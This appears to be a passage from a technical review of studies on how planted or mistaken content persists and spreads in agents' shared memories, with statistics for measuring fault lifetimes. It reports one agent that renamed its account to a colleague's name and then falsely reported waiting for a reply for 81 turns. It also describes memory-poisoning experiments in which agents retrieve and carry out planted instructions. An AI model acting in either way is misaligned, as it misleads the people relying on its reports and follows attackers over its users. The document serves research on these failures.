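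Agents often retrieved the instruction without carrying it out. They carried it out in 14% to 24% of the sessions that retrieved it with the plain wording, and in 29% to 64% with the reworded version. *MemoryDojo* suggests that several copies may make an instruction look like an established requirement. Obeying the instruction could also increase the number of copies, because an agent that obeys leaves a record of having done so. We can't distinguish these two explanations from the shares alone.

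A copy in the store also doesn't guarantee exposure. In one banking run, Graphiti had saved the instruction word for word, but its search returned extracted facts that left it out. In Memora, a search that matches a harmless fact can return poisoned text, because the software adds the session linked to that fact. An experimenter who only searches the store for copies would misjudge exposure in both systems.

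A nearly empty test memory can also exaggerate spread. When the experimenters loaded about 50 unrelated conversations into memory beforehand, the share of later sessions that retrieved planted content fell from 70% to 38% with A-MEM and from 56% to 8% with Letta. These runs mixed tasks from all four subject areas.

### A preference that spreads through examples

Agents can pick up habits as well as statements from a shared memory. *Memory Contagion* (Liu, 2026) tested whether a biased evaluator's preferences could reach a later agent through stored examples. The June study covers one pass of the loop, in which a source agent fills the memory and a target agent then reads it.

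The source agent wrote four answers to each question. An evaluator that favoured long answers picked one of the four for the memory, and an unbiased evaluator picked one for a clean memory. The target agent then answered new questions using examples from one memory or the other. Liu compared the two sets of scores using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount by which the scores in one set would have to move to match the other.

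The distance was 13.18 (95% interval 9.05 to 21.10) with the older model, DeepSeek-Chat, and 0.00 with the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro. It was also 0.00 in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for authoritative phrases such as "studies show" did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. An earlier run had given a distance of 11.45 for that preference, but nobody could reproduce it.

Liu acknowledges that the selection method may inflate the effect. The answer the evaluator picks from the four may also be more fluent or better organised, and the target agent may imitate those qualities. The distance would then reflect much more than a preference for length. Padding one fixed answer with neutral text would be a better test.

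The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. The selected answers averaged 298 words, compared with 290 in the clean memory. Scores run from 0 to 1 before a length bonus, measured in standard deviations, is added, so a shift of 13 seems far too large for a difference of eight words.

The distances of exactly 0.00 are also doubtful, because almost any change to a prompt slightly alters the length of an answer. The two memories may have held the same answers, or the examples may never have reached the model. In the tests of authoritative phrases on ordinary questions, all the candidate answers scored about the same, so the evaluator may have had no basis for preferring one. If so, those runs planted no bias and can't show that bias fails to spread.

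Liu also mixed biased and clean examples in different proportions:

| Share of biased examples | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance for length bias | 1.2 | 3.8 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |

The study concludes from this that there is "no observed safe threshold". That is true of the five shares in the table, but the lowest was 20%. A straight line through the five values reaches zero at a share of about 6%, so they are compatible with a threshold there. A distance also can't be negative, so chance alone can produce small positive values. Comparing two different clean memories would show whether 1.2 is larger than chance would produce.

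### Rules for admitting claims to a shared memory

A team can try to stop the loop when an agent writes to memory. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for deciding which claims enter a memory shared by six agents. In each of six rounds, the agents read the current shared memory and any new sources assigned to them, then propose one-sentence claims and cite their sources. A rule accepts or withholds each claim. After the last round, a separate agent, called the consumer, answers a question using only the shared memory.

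All the facts are invented, so the experimenters know which are true and which sources copy one another. They used four kinds of scenario:

- **Agreement:** one agent receives a fact, and in half the cases a second agent receives independent support for it.
- **Conflict:** two agents receive incompatible claims, and an official record settles the matter two rounds later. For instance, two web pages name different people as the new head of a county board.
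- **Mixed:** a later source makes sense only with a background fact from an earlier one.
- **Two sources:** one agent receives a claim together with a copy, a rewording or an independent restatement of it.

The main rules differ in which claims they accept. The share-everything rule accepts all of them. The majority vote accepts a claim if at least one cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it. The independent-source rule requires two supporting sources that are not near-copies of each other. The source-type rule requires a recent source labelled as authoritative and no contradiction. In a fifth version, a language model decides whether to accept each claim.

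The September study ran 100 set-ups on each of four models. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, the strongest of them:

| Rule | Damage | False claims admitted | True claims admitted | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 44% | 73% |
| Majority vote | 86% | 67% | 53% | 41% | 62% |
| Model as judge | 47% | 47% | 44% | 19% | 40% |
| Independent sources | 24% | 25% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
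| Source type | 11% | 12% | 35% | 6% | 60% |

*Damage* is the number of times a consumer read the memory while it held a false claim, as a percentage of that number when everything is shared. It measures exposure to false claims, not the harm they caused. The two admission columns give the percentages of proposed false and true claims that the rule admitted. *Wrong answers* is the share of all set-ups in which the consumer stated the false value. *Right answers* is the share of set-ups with a true value in which the consumer stated that value. Damage and right answers are more informative together, because a rule that admitted nothing would score zero on both.

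The majority vote barely improves on sharing everything. With Claude Opus 5, the vote admitted a larger share of the false claims than of the true ones. With Qwen3.5-9B, it admitted every false claim, because each came with a supporting source.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B show why an experimenter needs to count both records and readers. The majority vote rejected 89% of that model's false claims, yet damage was 98%. The Llama agents kept restating the same falsehoods, usually without a source, and the vote rejected the restatements, but one accepted copy was enough to expose every reader.

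Removing duplicates has the same weakness. When Li and colleagues used Mem0 as the shared memory, it merged 86% of the Llama agents' accepted claims into existing records. The share of set-ups that ended with a false claim in memory fell only from 63% to 60%, although a count of derived records would have suggested a big improvement.

The independent-source rule reduces damage mainly by rejecting nearly every claim. In the agreement, conflict and mixed scenarios, it admitted no claims, true or false, even where two agents held independent evidence for the same fact. This is probably because the rule counts only the sources one agent cites for one claim, so evidence held by different agents is never combined.

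Where the rule did admit claims, the form of the second source mattered more than the truth:

| Second source | Admitted when false | Admitted when true |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy | 0% | 0% |
| Reworded copy | 72% | 100% |
| Independent restatement | 90% | 100% |

The percentages combine results from two to four models, with ten set-ups per model. Li and colleagues also tested the rule with perfect information about which sources were copies. It then rejected every reworded copy but still admitted 95% of the false claims with independent support, because detecting copies cannot reveal when independent sources are wrong.

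The source-type rule did best partly because the truth usually carried the authoritative label in these scenarios. When a reworded falsehood carried the label, the consumer repeated the falsehood in 70% of set-ups. The rule also produced no right answers in the mixed scenarios.

When the memory held a single false claim with no true one beside it, consumers stated the false claim 97% to 99% of the time. Much of that rate comes from the test's design, because the prompt described the memory as "vetted beliefs" and told the consumer to use nothing else. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often an agent with other sources would accept a false claim. When a true claim was also present, the consumer gave only the false value in 24 of 160 cases (15%) and named both values in another 46 (29%).

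### How much the loop adds in six rounds

To isolate the effect of the loop, Li and colleagues stopped the agents from reading the shared memory but still let them write to it. They ran 60 set-ups each for Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.5-9B under the sharing-everything condition. The Claude agents proposed 2.2 claims per set-up, down from 8.3, so about three quarters of what they wrote depended on reading the memory. False claims stayed at 0.5 per set-up, and the share of set-ups that ended with a false claim in memory was 42% with reading and 45% without.

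Li and colleagues conclude that the loop "adds agreement to falsehoods already supplied" by the sources. Their count offers little support for this, because the number of false claims hardly changed. Most of the added text was apparently true claims, hedges and comments. The Llama agents, which proposed about seven false claims per set-up, would have been a better test, but the comparison did not include them.

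Six rounds also leave little time for an error to build on itself. The longest test of the loop so far had no team.

### A store that fills with its own errors

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (September 2026), one model reads and writes its own store, which never deletes anything. The store starts with ten records about an invented company. In the main experiment, nine of them give a figure with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the software picks eight records at random, asks the model for the figure and adds the answer to the store.

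The final store has 160 records, always including the one true record from the start, so the false share can't exceed 159/160, or 99.4%. Many runs ended at or near that limit. The model itself wrote every false record added after the start, so no attacker was needed beyond that point.

A simple calculation shows which way the store should move on average. Let *n* be the number of records and *f* the share that are false, and let *g* be the probability that the model's next answer is false. After that answer, the expected false share is (*nf* + *g*)/(*n* + 1), which is a change of

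(*g* − *f*) / (*n* + 1)

The share of false entries in the store therefore falls, on average, if the model's new entries are false less often than the existing ones. For example, if 90% of the store is false, a model that is wrong 80% of the time still tends to lower that share.

Four of the five models in the main experiment met this condition at the start, yet most of their stores ended up mostly false. Across 220 runs, 173 ended with at least 51% false records, 39 with at most 31%, and eight in between. The average final share of false records was 79%, but only 18 runs finished within ten percentage points of it. The two gemma-3-27b runs described earlier, one almost entirely true and the other almost entirely false, were extreme examples of this split.

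The reason the runs split this way is still unknown. The direction of the first two writes predicted the outcome in 12 of 15 early runs, which suggests that small stores are easily pushed toward one outcome. But *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* shows that the store's small size alone can't explain why the outcome is settled so early.

Two larger models, neither of them current, did no better. All 20 stores ended mostly false with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 14 of 20 did with GPT-4o.

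A memory can still hold correct information after an agent using it gives a wrong answer. In separate stores with 90% false records, four models answered correctly in 12% to 23% of single attempts. With eight independent retrievals, at least one answer was correct for 62% to 75% of the questions. Experimenters should therefore query the memory several times before deciding whether it can still supply a correct answer.

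### When a store cleans itself

The table lists what changed the outcome in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. "Taken over" means that a store ended mostly false.

| What varied | More favourable case | Less favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | Well-known capitals: the model repeated a unanimous falsehood 41% of the time | Little-known capitals: 71% |
| When 15 true records arrived | At the start: 20% of stores taken over | At the end: 40% |
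| Search by similarity instead of at random | Store starts 10% false: 3% taken over, down from 53% | Store starts 90% false: 100%, up from 93% |
| Majority rule for new records | Store starts 10% false: helped or made no difference | Store starts 90% false: every model's store ended about 99% false |

The majority rule fails because it admits a new record only if that record agrees with most of those already stored. Suppose the sales memory holds the false entry and five records that repeat it. When the checker writes that the true figure is 10,500, the rule counts all six records against the correction and rejects it. The same rule protects a memory that starts out mostly true, so a test on a clean memory would make the rule look safe.

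A store that starts mostly true can still go wrong without such a rule. With gemma-3-27b, one false record among ten was enough to take over 10 of 20 stores. The reason is that one record can appear in many searches. If a search returns *k* records and falsehoods are rare, it includes a false one with probability of about *kf*. If the model copies a lone false record with probability *c*, its next answer is false with probability of about *kfc*. That is greater than *f* when

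*c* > 1/*k*

When each search returns eight records, a falsehood in one of them tends to spread if the model copies it more than one time in eight when the other seven records contradict it. In 353 of 360 runs on questions about real capitals, comparing the measured copying rate with this threshold correctly predicted whether the share of false records would rise or fall.

True records from outside help most when they arrive early, before the model has copied the falsehood many times. The schedules ranked in the same order when the experimenters repeated the test with 220 runs for each, but the percentages in the table come from only 15 runs each. With no true records from outside, 47% of stores went bad in the smaller sample and 79% in the larger one.

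Similarity search changed the outcome for a different reason. In a check before the main test, it returned the same eight records at all 59 consecutive steps examined, so the model kept answering from those records. Its answers pushed the store towards being almost entirely true or almost entirely false, whichever it had started closer to. Derived records accumulated without affecting the answers, but they could start to matter if someone changed the search software or asked a question that matched them better. Experimenters should therefore test a shared memory with the search method the team will use.

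## Measuring how long the fault lasts

In the sales example, the false figure stayed in the store for ten steps, but a plan item based on it was still wrong when the run ended. Because a single duration can't describe both, an experimenter needs to measure several, all starting at the step where the false entry goes in.

### Reading the clocks off the six-agent log

| Clock | Stops when | In the sales log (planting at step 4) |
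|---|---|---|
| Time to first use | An agent first adopts the false content | Step 6, after 2 steps |
| Time to detection | An agent flags the entry | Step 13, after 9 steps |
| Record lifetime | Someone corrects or removes the planted entry | Step 14, after 10 steps |
| Influence lifetime | No record or output in use still depends on the false content | Not by step 20, so more than 16 steps |

The *record lifetime* covers only the planted entry. The *influence lifetime* also covers everything built on that entry, so a single uncorrected record can prolong the influence lifetime. Revenue record D1 stayed wrong for four steps after the sales entry was right again, and no agent ever corrected plan item D2. The store held three wrong records from step 9, two from step 14 and one from step 18.

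The gaps between the clocks show how long each stage took. Seven steps passed between the first use of the false figure and the checker's warning. The correction took one step, so a faster correction would have saved at most one step. An earlier check would have helped far more, because no derived record existed before step 6.

The influence lifetime also depends on what counts as "in use". The final report replaces the writer's draft from step 11, so an experimenter might reasonably ignore the draft from then on. The report remains in use for as long as people rely on it, possibly long after the agents have stopped. The experimenter should decide how to treat such cases before the run.

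### Steps, turns, sessions and hours

| Unit | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Step (one agent's action) | Comparing runs of the same team | The count changes if the log splits or merges actions |
| Turn (one exchange in a conversation) | Tests of a single assistant | One turn may involve no tool calls or fifty |
| Session (one task, started afresh) | Memories that agents keep between tasks, as in *MemoryDojo* | Sessions differ in length, and weeks may pass between them |
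| Wall-clock time | Harm outside the system | It depends on the speed of the models and on waiting time |

Wang and colleagues, who annotated the 95 failed runs discussed earlier, describe a case in which the fault's duration looks very different depending on the unit used to measure it. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 agent actions, but only two of the agent's changes affected outside systems: the renamed account and the misdirected message. Nobody restored the account name, so that error outlasted the run in wall-clock time.

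Steps are usually the best main unit for a shared store, but a study should also count how often agents read the false entry. In the sales log, agents read it twice in ten steps, and the second reader caught the error. If an entry stays wrong for 1,000 steps but no agent reads it, no agent has had a chance to catch the error.

Dividing a fault's lifetime by the length of a run makes short and long tasks comparable. The length of the paired clean run is a safer denominator than that of the faulty run, which the fault itself can change. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task from 20 operations to 80. A false entry that lasts 16 steps takes up 80% of a 20-step run, but only 20% if it also adds 60 steps to the run.

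### Runs that end before the correction

Many runs end with the false entry still in place. Such a run is *censored*, meaning the lifetime exceeds the time observed by an unknown amount.

For example, an experimenter plants the same fault in ten runs and follows each for 20 steps after planting. Agents correct the entry after 3, 5, 5, 8 and 12 steps in five of the runs, and never in the other five. There are at least three ways to summarise this:

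- **The mean of the corrected runs** is (3 + 5 + 5 + 8 + 12) / 5 = 6.6 steps. It ignores the five runs in which the fault lasted longest.
- **The mean time uncorrected within 20 steps** counts each censored run as 20. It is (33 + 5 × 20) / 10 = 13.3 steps.
- **The median from the survival curve** is 12 steps, the first point at which no more than half of the entries are still uncorrected.

A *survival curve* shows the share of faults that remain at each time. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the shares that got through each correction time:

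*K*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ), over all correction times *t*ᵢ ≤ *t*

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of runs still under observation and uncorrected just before time *t*ᵢ, and *d*ᵢ is the number of those runs that agents corrected at *t*ᵢ.

| Steps since planting | Uncorrected just before | Corrected | Share still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 2 | 70% |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
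| 12 | 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 20 | 5 | 0 | 50% |

Studies should publish the whole curve and the number of censored runs. If there is room for only one number, the mean time uncorrected is the best choice, as long as the 20-step window is stated with it. The median is fragile here because if agents had corrected one fewer run, the curve would never have reached 50%, and we could say only that the median was above 20 steps.

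The mean of the corrected runs can make a worse system look better, so it should never be reported alone. If a second team corrected only two of its ten runs, after 3 and 5 steps, its mean would be 4 steps, which looks faster than the first team's 6.6. But its mean time uncorrected across all ten runs would be 16.8 steps, compared with 13.3 for the first team.

Because every run lasted the full 20 steps, the product in the formula gives the same result as counting uncorrected runs. The product is useful when some runs stop early. If one of the five uncorrected runs had crashed after 6 steps, six runs would have remained at step 8 and five at step 12. The curve would then end at 0.9 × 7/9 × 5/6 × 4/5, or about 47%. Dropping the crashed run would give 44%, and counting it as uncorrected for all 20 steps would give 50%.

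Wang and colleagues searched the 58 runs of one agent team in the Who&When collection and found that a model provider's content filter had stopped 26 of them. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. An experimenter who mistook such a crash for a normal ending would record the fault as uncorrected, even though the agents had lost the chance to correct it.

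The Kaplan–Meier method also assumes that runs which stop early would have had the same chance of correction as the rest. This may be false for agents, because a team that overlooks an error can finish sooner than one that notices it and spends extra steps checking. Uncorrected runs would then tend to leave the sample early, and the curve would fall too fast. Following every run for the same number of steps, and giving further tasks to teams that finish early, avoids most of this bias.

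Another limitation of a survival curve is that it treats a correction as final. The fault returns if a later agent copies the false figure from D1 back into the store. Where this is likely, it's better to plot the share of runs that contain the error at each step, which can rise as well as fall.

### Ten turns with four kinds of false content

Wang, whose four-agent pipeline appears above, also tested whether the influence of planted content fades during a conversation. This test had a single model and no shared store. Wang injected the content at the start, added unrelated turns, and asked questions at intervals up to turn 10 to see whether the model still followed it. A second language model judged the answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with ten seeds for each kind of content:

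| Injected content | Followed at turn 0 | Followed at turn 10 | 95% interval at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, such as always recommending Python | 100% | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| Instruction | 100% | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| Persona, such as a style of signing off | 90% | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| False fact: the capital of France is Lyon | 0% | 0% | 0% to 28% |

The interval for ten out of ten may look surprisingly wide. Wang used the Wilson interval, which for an observed share *p* in *n* trials is

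(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. When *p* = 1, the upper end is 1 and the lower end simplifies to *n* / (*n* + *z*²). For ten trials this is 10 / 13.84, or 72%. If the true rate were 75%, ten successes in a row would still happen about once in 18 attempts, so ten trials can't rule it out.

The rate of decay is even harder to estimate. If the true share of conversations that still showed the preference at turn 10 were 72%, and the model dropped it at a constant rate, half of the conversations would be free of it after about 21 turns. A result of ten out of ten is consistent with both that half-life and no decay at all.

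Earlier versions of the paper gave half-lives in a table comparing repair methods, but those half-lives did not come from this test. Wang withdrew them because they could not be reproduced from the released data.

Wang then ran a longer test, of 20 turns, on three other models with only five seeds each. The results show how much persistence depends on the model:

| Injected content | Qwen2.5-coder-3B and 7B, turn 0 → turn 20 | GPT-4o-mini, turn 0 → turn 20 |
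|---|---|---|
| Preference | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 → 5 of 5 |
| Instruction | 0 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 → 5 of 5 |
| Persona | 5 of 5 → 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 → 5 of 5 |
| False fact | 0 of 5 → 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 → 0 of 5 |

The two Qwen models gave identical counts. They ignored the false fact at first but repeated it in every run at turn 20, while GPT-4o-mini never accepted it. Checking only at turn 0 would have missed the effect in three of the twelve combinations of model and content where it was complete by the end. Wang did not fit half-lives to these results because nearly every group of five runs was unanimous and the curves jumped suddenly.

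Only preferences persisted in all four models. Wang suggests that a model can check a false fact against what it learned in training but has nothing to check a preference against. The Qwen results show that this check is unreliable.

The test also doesn't measure whether the injected text still influences a model after the text is removed. Nothing in the procedure removes it, so it probably stayed in the model's input throughout the conversation. If so, the persona faded while its source was still in the input, but the 100% rates show only that the models kept following text they could still read. Measuring any lasting influence would require deleting the text partway through the conversation.

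### False values in one agent's memory

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao et al., November 2026) tracked false values through the memory of a single assistant that answers questions about long conversations that include text and images. The assistant turns each exchange into a record and may later merge that record with newer ones. A merge can copy an error or restore the correct fact.

The experimenters altered records soon after the assistant wrote them, then continued the conversation, including all later merges. To account for ordinary variation, they repeated each run with a harmless edit that only reordered sentences. The model was Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B.

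At the end of the conversation, 80% of 133 distorted values were still in memory. The test had the model answer the relevant question from the affected records alone, so a reworded error still counted. When the edit had removed a fact instead of changing it, the fact was still missing in 65% of 130 cases.

The 80% is the share of false values that remained at the end, so it doesn't measure how long they lasted. The edits were at different points in the conversations, so some false values went through many more merges than others. Repeating the question after every merge would have given a correction time for the 20% that were corrected and a censoring time for the rest.

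A false value that stays in memory does not always do harm. Jiang and colleagues separated the cases by whether other records or images still supported the right answer:

| Other evidence for the right answer? | Distortions | Wrong after distortion | Wrong after harmless edit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 75 | 71% | 3% | 68 points |
| Yes | 58 | 12% | 2% | 10 points |

A study of duration should state whether the store holds a second source for the planted fact. If it does, the record may last a long time but cause little damage.

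In this system, an error's influence mostly ended when the error was undone. Across all kinds of injected error, the assistant gave 267 wrong answers. Undoing only the injected error corrected 209 of them. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred after the harmless edit, and only 3 stayed wrong. But each question drew directly on the memory, and no other agent had built a plan or report on the false value. In the sales example, by contrast, restoring the entry left D2 as wrong as before.

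When the assistant reviewed its own answers without knowing they were wrong, it found no problem in two thirds of the distortion cases, because the false record appeared to support the answer.

Jiang and colleagues also let the assistant try to repair 247 wrong answers in up to five rounds. From the second round on, the assistant knew that its previous answer was wrong. They published how many questions reached each round, which is enough to draw a survival curve:

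| After round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share still wrong | 73% | 58% | 49% | 40% | 38% |

The median is three rounds, but the curve is almost flat by the fifth, so more rounds of the same kind would probably have made little difference. Roughly half of these failures came from hiding the right record from the search, with nothing false in memory. The curve therefore measures how long wrong answers lasted, which may differ from how long false records last.

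### When the source of a falsehood leaves

A false claim might also fade once its source stops repeating it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, a separate study from the REPA model described earlier. They compare the result to the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory.

The network has six agents. One, the fabricator, promotes an invented claim, such as one about a nonexistent new member of a pop group. The other five are not instructed to favour the claim. In each round, every agent searches a shared simulated web, reads its neighbours' messages, states whether it accepts the claim and updates a private memory. Agents that accept the claim also publish an article supporting it, which others can find. The shared web makes this a fairly direct test of shared state,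 although the false claim also spreads through messages.

In the persistence test, the fabricator was silent from round 5 onward, but its articles and the other agents' memories remained. The team compared acceptance of 540 claims, at four levels of plausibility, between rounds 5 and 10. With Qwen3-8B, acceptance of the most plausible claims was 95.5% in both rounds, and acceptance of impossible claims went from 71.4% to 71.1%. With Llama-3.1-8B, acceptance in both rounds was 73.3% for the most plausible claims and 56.9% for impossible ones. The change was at most 0.8 percentage points at every level of plausibility. Keeping the fabricator active for all ten rounds raised acceptance by at most 2.6 percentage points.

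False beliefs outlasted the fabricator's activity. The fabricator left at round 5, but both the influence lifetime and the record lifetime were still running at round 10, and nobody had deleted the false articles. The experiment had no condition that removed the articles but kept the agents' private memories, so it can't show whether the agents would have held on to the belief or were simply finding the same articles again.

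A related test suggests that the articles strongly affect acceptance. With Qwen3-8B and an active fabricator, acceptance was 85.0% when agents could use only the web and 6.6% when they had only private memory. But the agents with only private memory received no messages or search results, so they had no false evidence to remember, and the 6.6% is weak evidence of how long a belief lasts once it has formed.

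The average acceptance rate could also have stayed stable because some agents dropped the claim while others accepted it. Tracking each agent separately would show how long individual beliefs last. The withdrawal test used only two small models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 accepted far fewer claims in the main experiment, 39.9% and 50.4% on average, but the team did not test whether their beliefs persisted.

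Corrections changed the result much more than the fabricator's silence did. In tests with Qwen3-8B, Yu and colleagues introduced corrections from round 6, after the fabricator had stopped. Without corrections, 84.4% of agents accepted the claim at the end. Articles refuting it lowered this to 57.1%, and a correction sent directly to every agent to 27.8%.

The earlier stability may be partly due to a lack of contrary evidence. The claims concerned things that do not exist, and the experimenters had checked beforehand that no page on the simulated web mentioned them. Until the corrections arrived, the agents had little except their own general knowledge to contradict the false articles.

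### Whether anyone had the chance to correct it

A false entry can last because agents disregard the evidence against it, or because no such evidence reaches them. This distinction is central to SSCBench, by He and colleagues. They argue that a run shows an agent adopted a falsehood despite contrary evidence only if that evidence reached the agent before it first used the false claim. The same reasoning applies to duration. A run can measure how readily agents correct an error only if they saw something that contradicted it.

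He and colleagues set strict conditions for such evidence. It must concern the same item and point in time as the false claim, come from a source at least as authoritative, and be independent of the injected fault. The agent must also be able to see why the evidence contradicts the claim. For instance, a product catalogue refutes a wrong option in a customer's order only once the agent knows which catalogue product the order refers to.

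The distinction greatly reduces the number of usable runs. In the test where a tool falsely reported a changed flight booking, agents adopted the report in 101 of 141 runs:

| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs that adopted the false report |
|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 17 |
| After first using it | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

In more than half of the 101 cases, the agent never saw the contradiction, so these should be counted as failures to look rather than failures to correct. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the booking, the number of runs in which agents reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115.

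The timing also varied between repetitions. He and colleagues ran 89 combinations of model and test case more than once, and 11 of them changed category between runs. For example, the evidence might arrive before use in one run and after use in another. An experimenter therefore has to record when the evidence arrived in every run and can't infer it from the test's design.

In 17 runs, the agent adopted the false report despite having already seen the evidence, and in 14 of these it still endorsed the report at the end. In another 27 runs, the agent adopted the report before the evidence arrived, and in 26 of these it no longer endorsed the report at the end. The timing of the evidence may not explain this difference, because the two groups contain different models. GPT-5.6 Terra accounts for 20 of the 27 late-evidence runs, while a DeepSeek Flash model accounts for at least 13 of the 17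 early-evidence runs. The early-evidence group also includes only agents that had already disregarded the evidence once.

He and colleagues separate three things that are often grouped together as "recovery": preventing the first error, revising the false belief later, and repairing what the error has already changed. Revising the belief does not by itself end the influence lifetime, because the customer may still have the wrong flight after the agent stops claiming the flight has changed.

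For a shared store, this adds a duration measured from when contrary evidence enters an agent's input. In the sales log, that happens only at step 13, when the checker opens the source document, and the duration is one step.

The survival curve should include runs in which no agent sees the evidence, because the false entry did last that long. These runs should be left out only when calculating how readily agents correct errors. In the ten-run example, if no agent had opened the source document in three of the five uncorrected runs, the agents would have corrected five of the seven errors they had a chance to catch. The store would still have been wrong at the end of five of the ten runs.

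### Errors that nobody planted

The natural failures that Wang and colleagues annotated in a November 2026 study seem to show even less correction. Other steps reused the wrong information a median of 5 times (range 2 to 8) between an error's origin and its visible symptom. In the 88 runs from Who&When, the median distance from origin to symptom was 5.5 steps, but the mean was 17.9 and the longest was 126. As with the delays in ChatDev, a few very long cases dominate the mean.

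A problem was flagged in 29 of the 95 runs (31%). The agent that had made the error or its coordinator flagged it in 17 of these, a tool or verifier in 9, and another agent in 3. In another 14 runs, an agent only expressed doubt, and nobody followed up. Agents responded in 34 runs. Four responses removed part of the wrong information, and none removed all of it.

These figures can't be compared with the correction rates from planted faults. Wang and colleagues sampled only failed runs, and they defined the main error in each run as the earliest one whose consequences reached the failure. An error that agents completely removed in time would not meet that definition, so a removal rate of zero is largely a result of the method.

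Their own comparison with human labels shows that agents did repair some errors. In 11 runs, the annotators placed the origin of the failure later than the step that human labellers had called decisive. In most of these runs, the labelled step was a real mistake that the agents later fixed, and a different, uncorrected mistake caused the failure.

Invented numbers can illustrate how large this selection effect can be. Suppose 200 runs each contain one false record. Agents notice the record in 120 runs and remove it in 100 of those. All 100 runs in which they remove it succeed, and the other 100 fail.

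| | All 200 runs | Only the 100 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents noticed the error | 60% | 20% |
| Agents removed the error | 50% | 0% |

The 31% detection rate is probably too low for the same reason, although nobody can say by how much without the successful runs. The distance from origin to symptom measures how long an error took to become visible. The wrong information was usually still there at that point, so this distance gives only a lower limit on influence lifetime.

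## Correcting the entry and checking that its effects are gone

Correcting a false entry fixes only that one record. By the time someone notices the error, other agents may have built on it, so the repair has to reach their work too. A full repair takes six stages:

1. Detect the false entry.
2. Block further use of it and of anything derived from it.
3. Correct the entry.
4. Find the derived records and outputs.
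5. Redo the steps that produced them, in their original order.
6. Test again, to see whether the error is gone and stays gone.

### Why the correction at step 14 came too late

In the sales log, the entry was correct again at step 14, but the publisher still issued a false report at step 16 because it worked from plan item D2 and never opened the entry.

Recomputing revenue record D1 earlier would not have corrected the report either, because the planner had written D2 from the old D1 at step 9 and had no reason to read D1 again. The table compares the actual run with a full repair, assuming that each action takes one step and that the publisher can wait.

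| Step | Actual run | Full repair |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Checker flags the entry | Checker flags the entry, and the software holds it along with D1, D2 and the draft |
| 14 | Entry goes back to 10,500 | Entry goes back to 10,500 |
| 15 | – | Analyst recomputes D1 as $210,000 |
| 16 | Publisher uses D2 in the final report | Planner rewrites D2 from the new D1 |
| 17 | – | Writer redoes the draft |
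| 18 | D1 gets its correct value | Publisher writes a correct report |
| 20 | D2 is still wrong | Experimenter tests the store again |

The report comes out two steps later, but it is correct. The record lifetime is 10 steps in both cases. The influence lifetime, which exceeded 16 steps in the actual run, falls to 13. The analyst has to go before the planner in the repair, because otherwise the planner would read $2.1 million again and write the same bad instruction.

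### Whether agents respond to a fault

Agents can notice a fault but fail to fix it, or fix it and still fail the task. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, February 2026) measured these outcomes separately. It injected 15 kinds of fault through prompts, agents' outputs and message routing, but none directly into a store.

| Where the fault arises | Faults |
|---|---|
| Planning | A plan that can't work; a plan with essential information removed |
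| Memory | Deleted conversation history; history compressed too far |
| Reasoning | False information in place of facts |
| Tool use | The wrong tool; a wrong argument; a malformed call |
| Agents' set-up | Mixed-up roles; an order to trust another agent blindly |
| The user's task | Contradictory demands; vague demands |
| Communication | Messages sent back to their sender, repeated many times, or sent to the wrong agents |

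The experiments used three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3. In MetaGPT, agents write software in a fixed sequence and share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and one of its agents judges each answer and sends bad ones back for revision. In Camel, two agents take turns giving and following instructions, in this case to shop on a simulated website.

The *robustness score* for a fault is

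*RS* = *N*(solved with the fault) / *N*(solved without it)

Only tasks that the system solved in its clean run count, so the score leaves out tasks that were too hard for it anyway. Three further rates follow the repair:

- Response: *O* = *N*(agents or software responded) / *N*(faults injected)
- Local repair: *L* = *N*(fault fixed) / *N*(responded)
- Final success: *S* = *N*(task solved) / *N*(responded)

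Suppose a system responds in 80 of 100 faulted tasks, and of those 80 it fixes the fault in 60 and solves 40. Then *O* is 80%, *L* is 75% and *S* is 50%. When *L* is higher than *S*, the system failed some tasks even though it had fixed the fault, as in the sales example.

The systems responded to at least 85% of tool faults and fixed every one they responded to, but the final success rate was as low as about 61% in some set-ups.

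MetaGPT's robustness scores ranged from almost perfect to zero:

| Fault in MetaGPT | Solvable tasks it still solved |
|---|---|
| Looped, repeated or misdirected messages | Over 93% |
| Essential information removed | Over 90% |
| A plan that can't work | 44% with DeepSeek-V3, 56% with GPT-5 |
| False information | 23% with DeepSeek-V3, 45% with GPT-5 |
| Mixed-up roles | 24% to 32% |
| Contradictory or vague demands | At most 14% |
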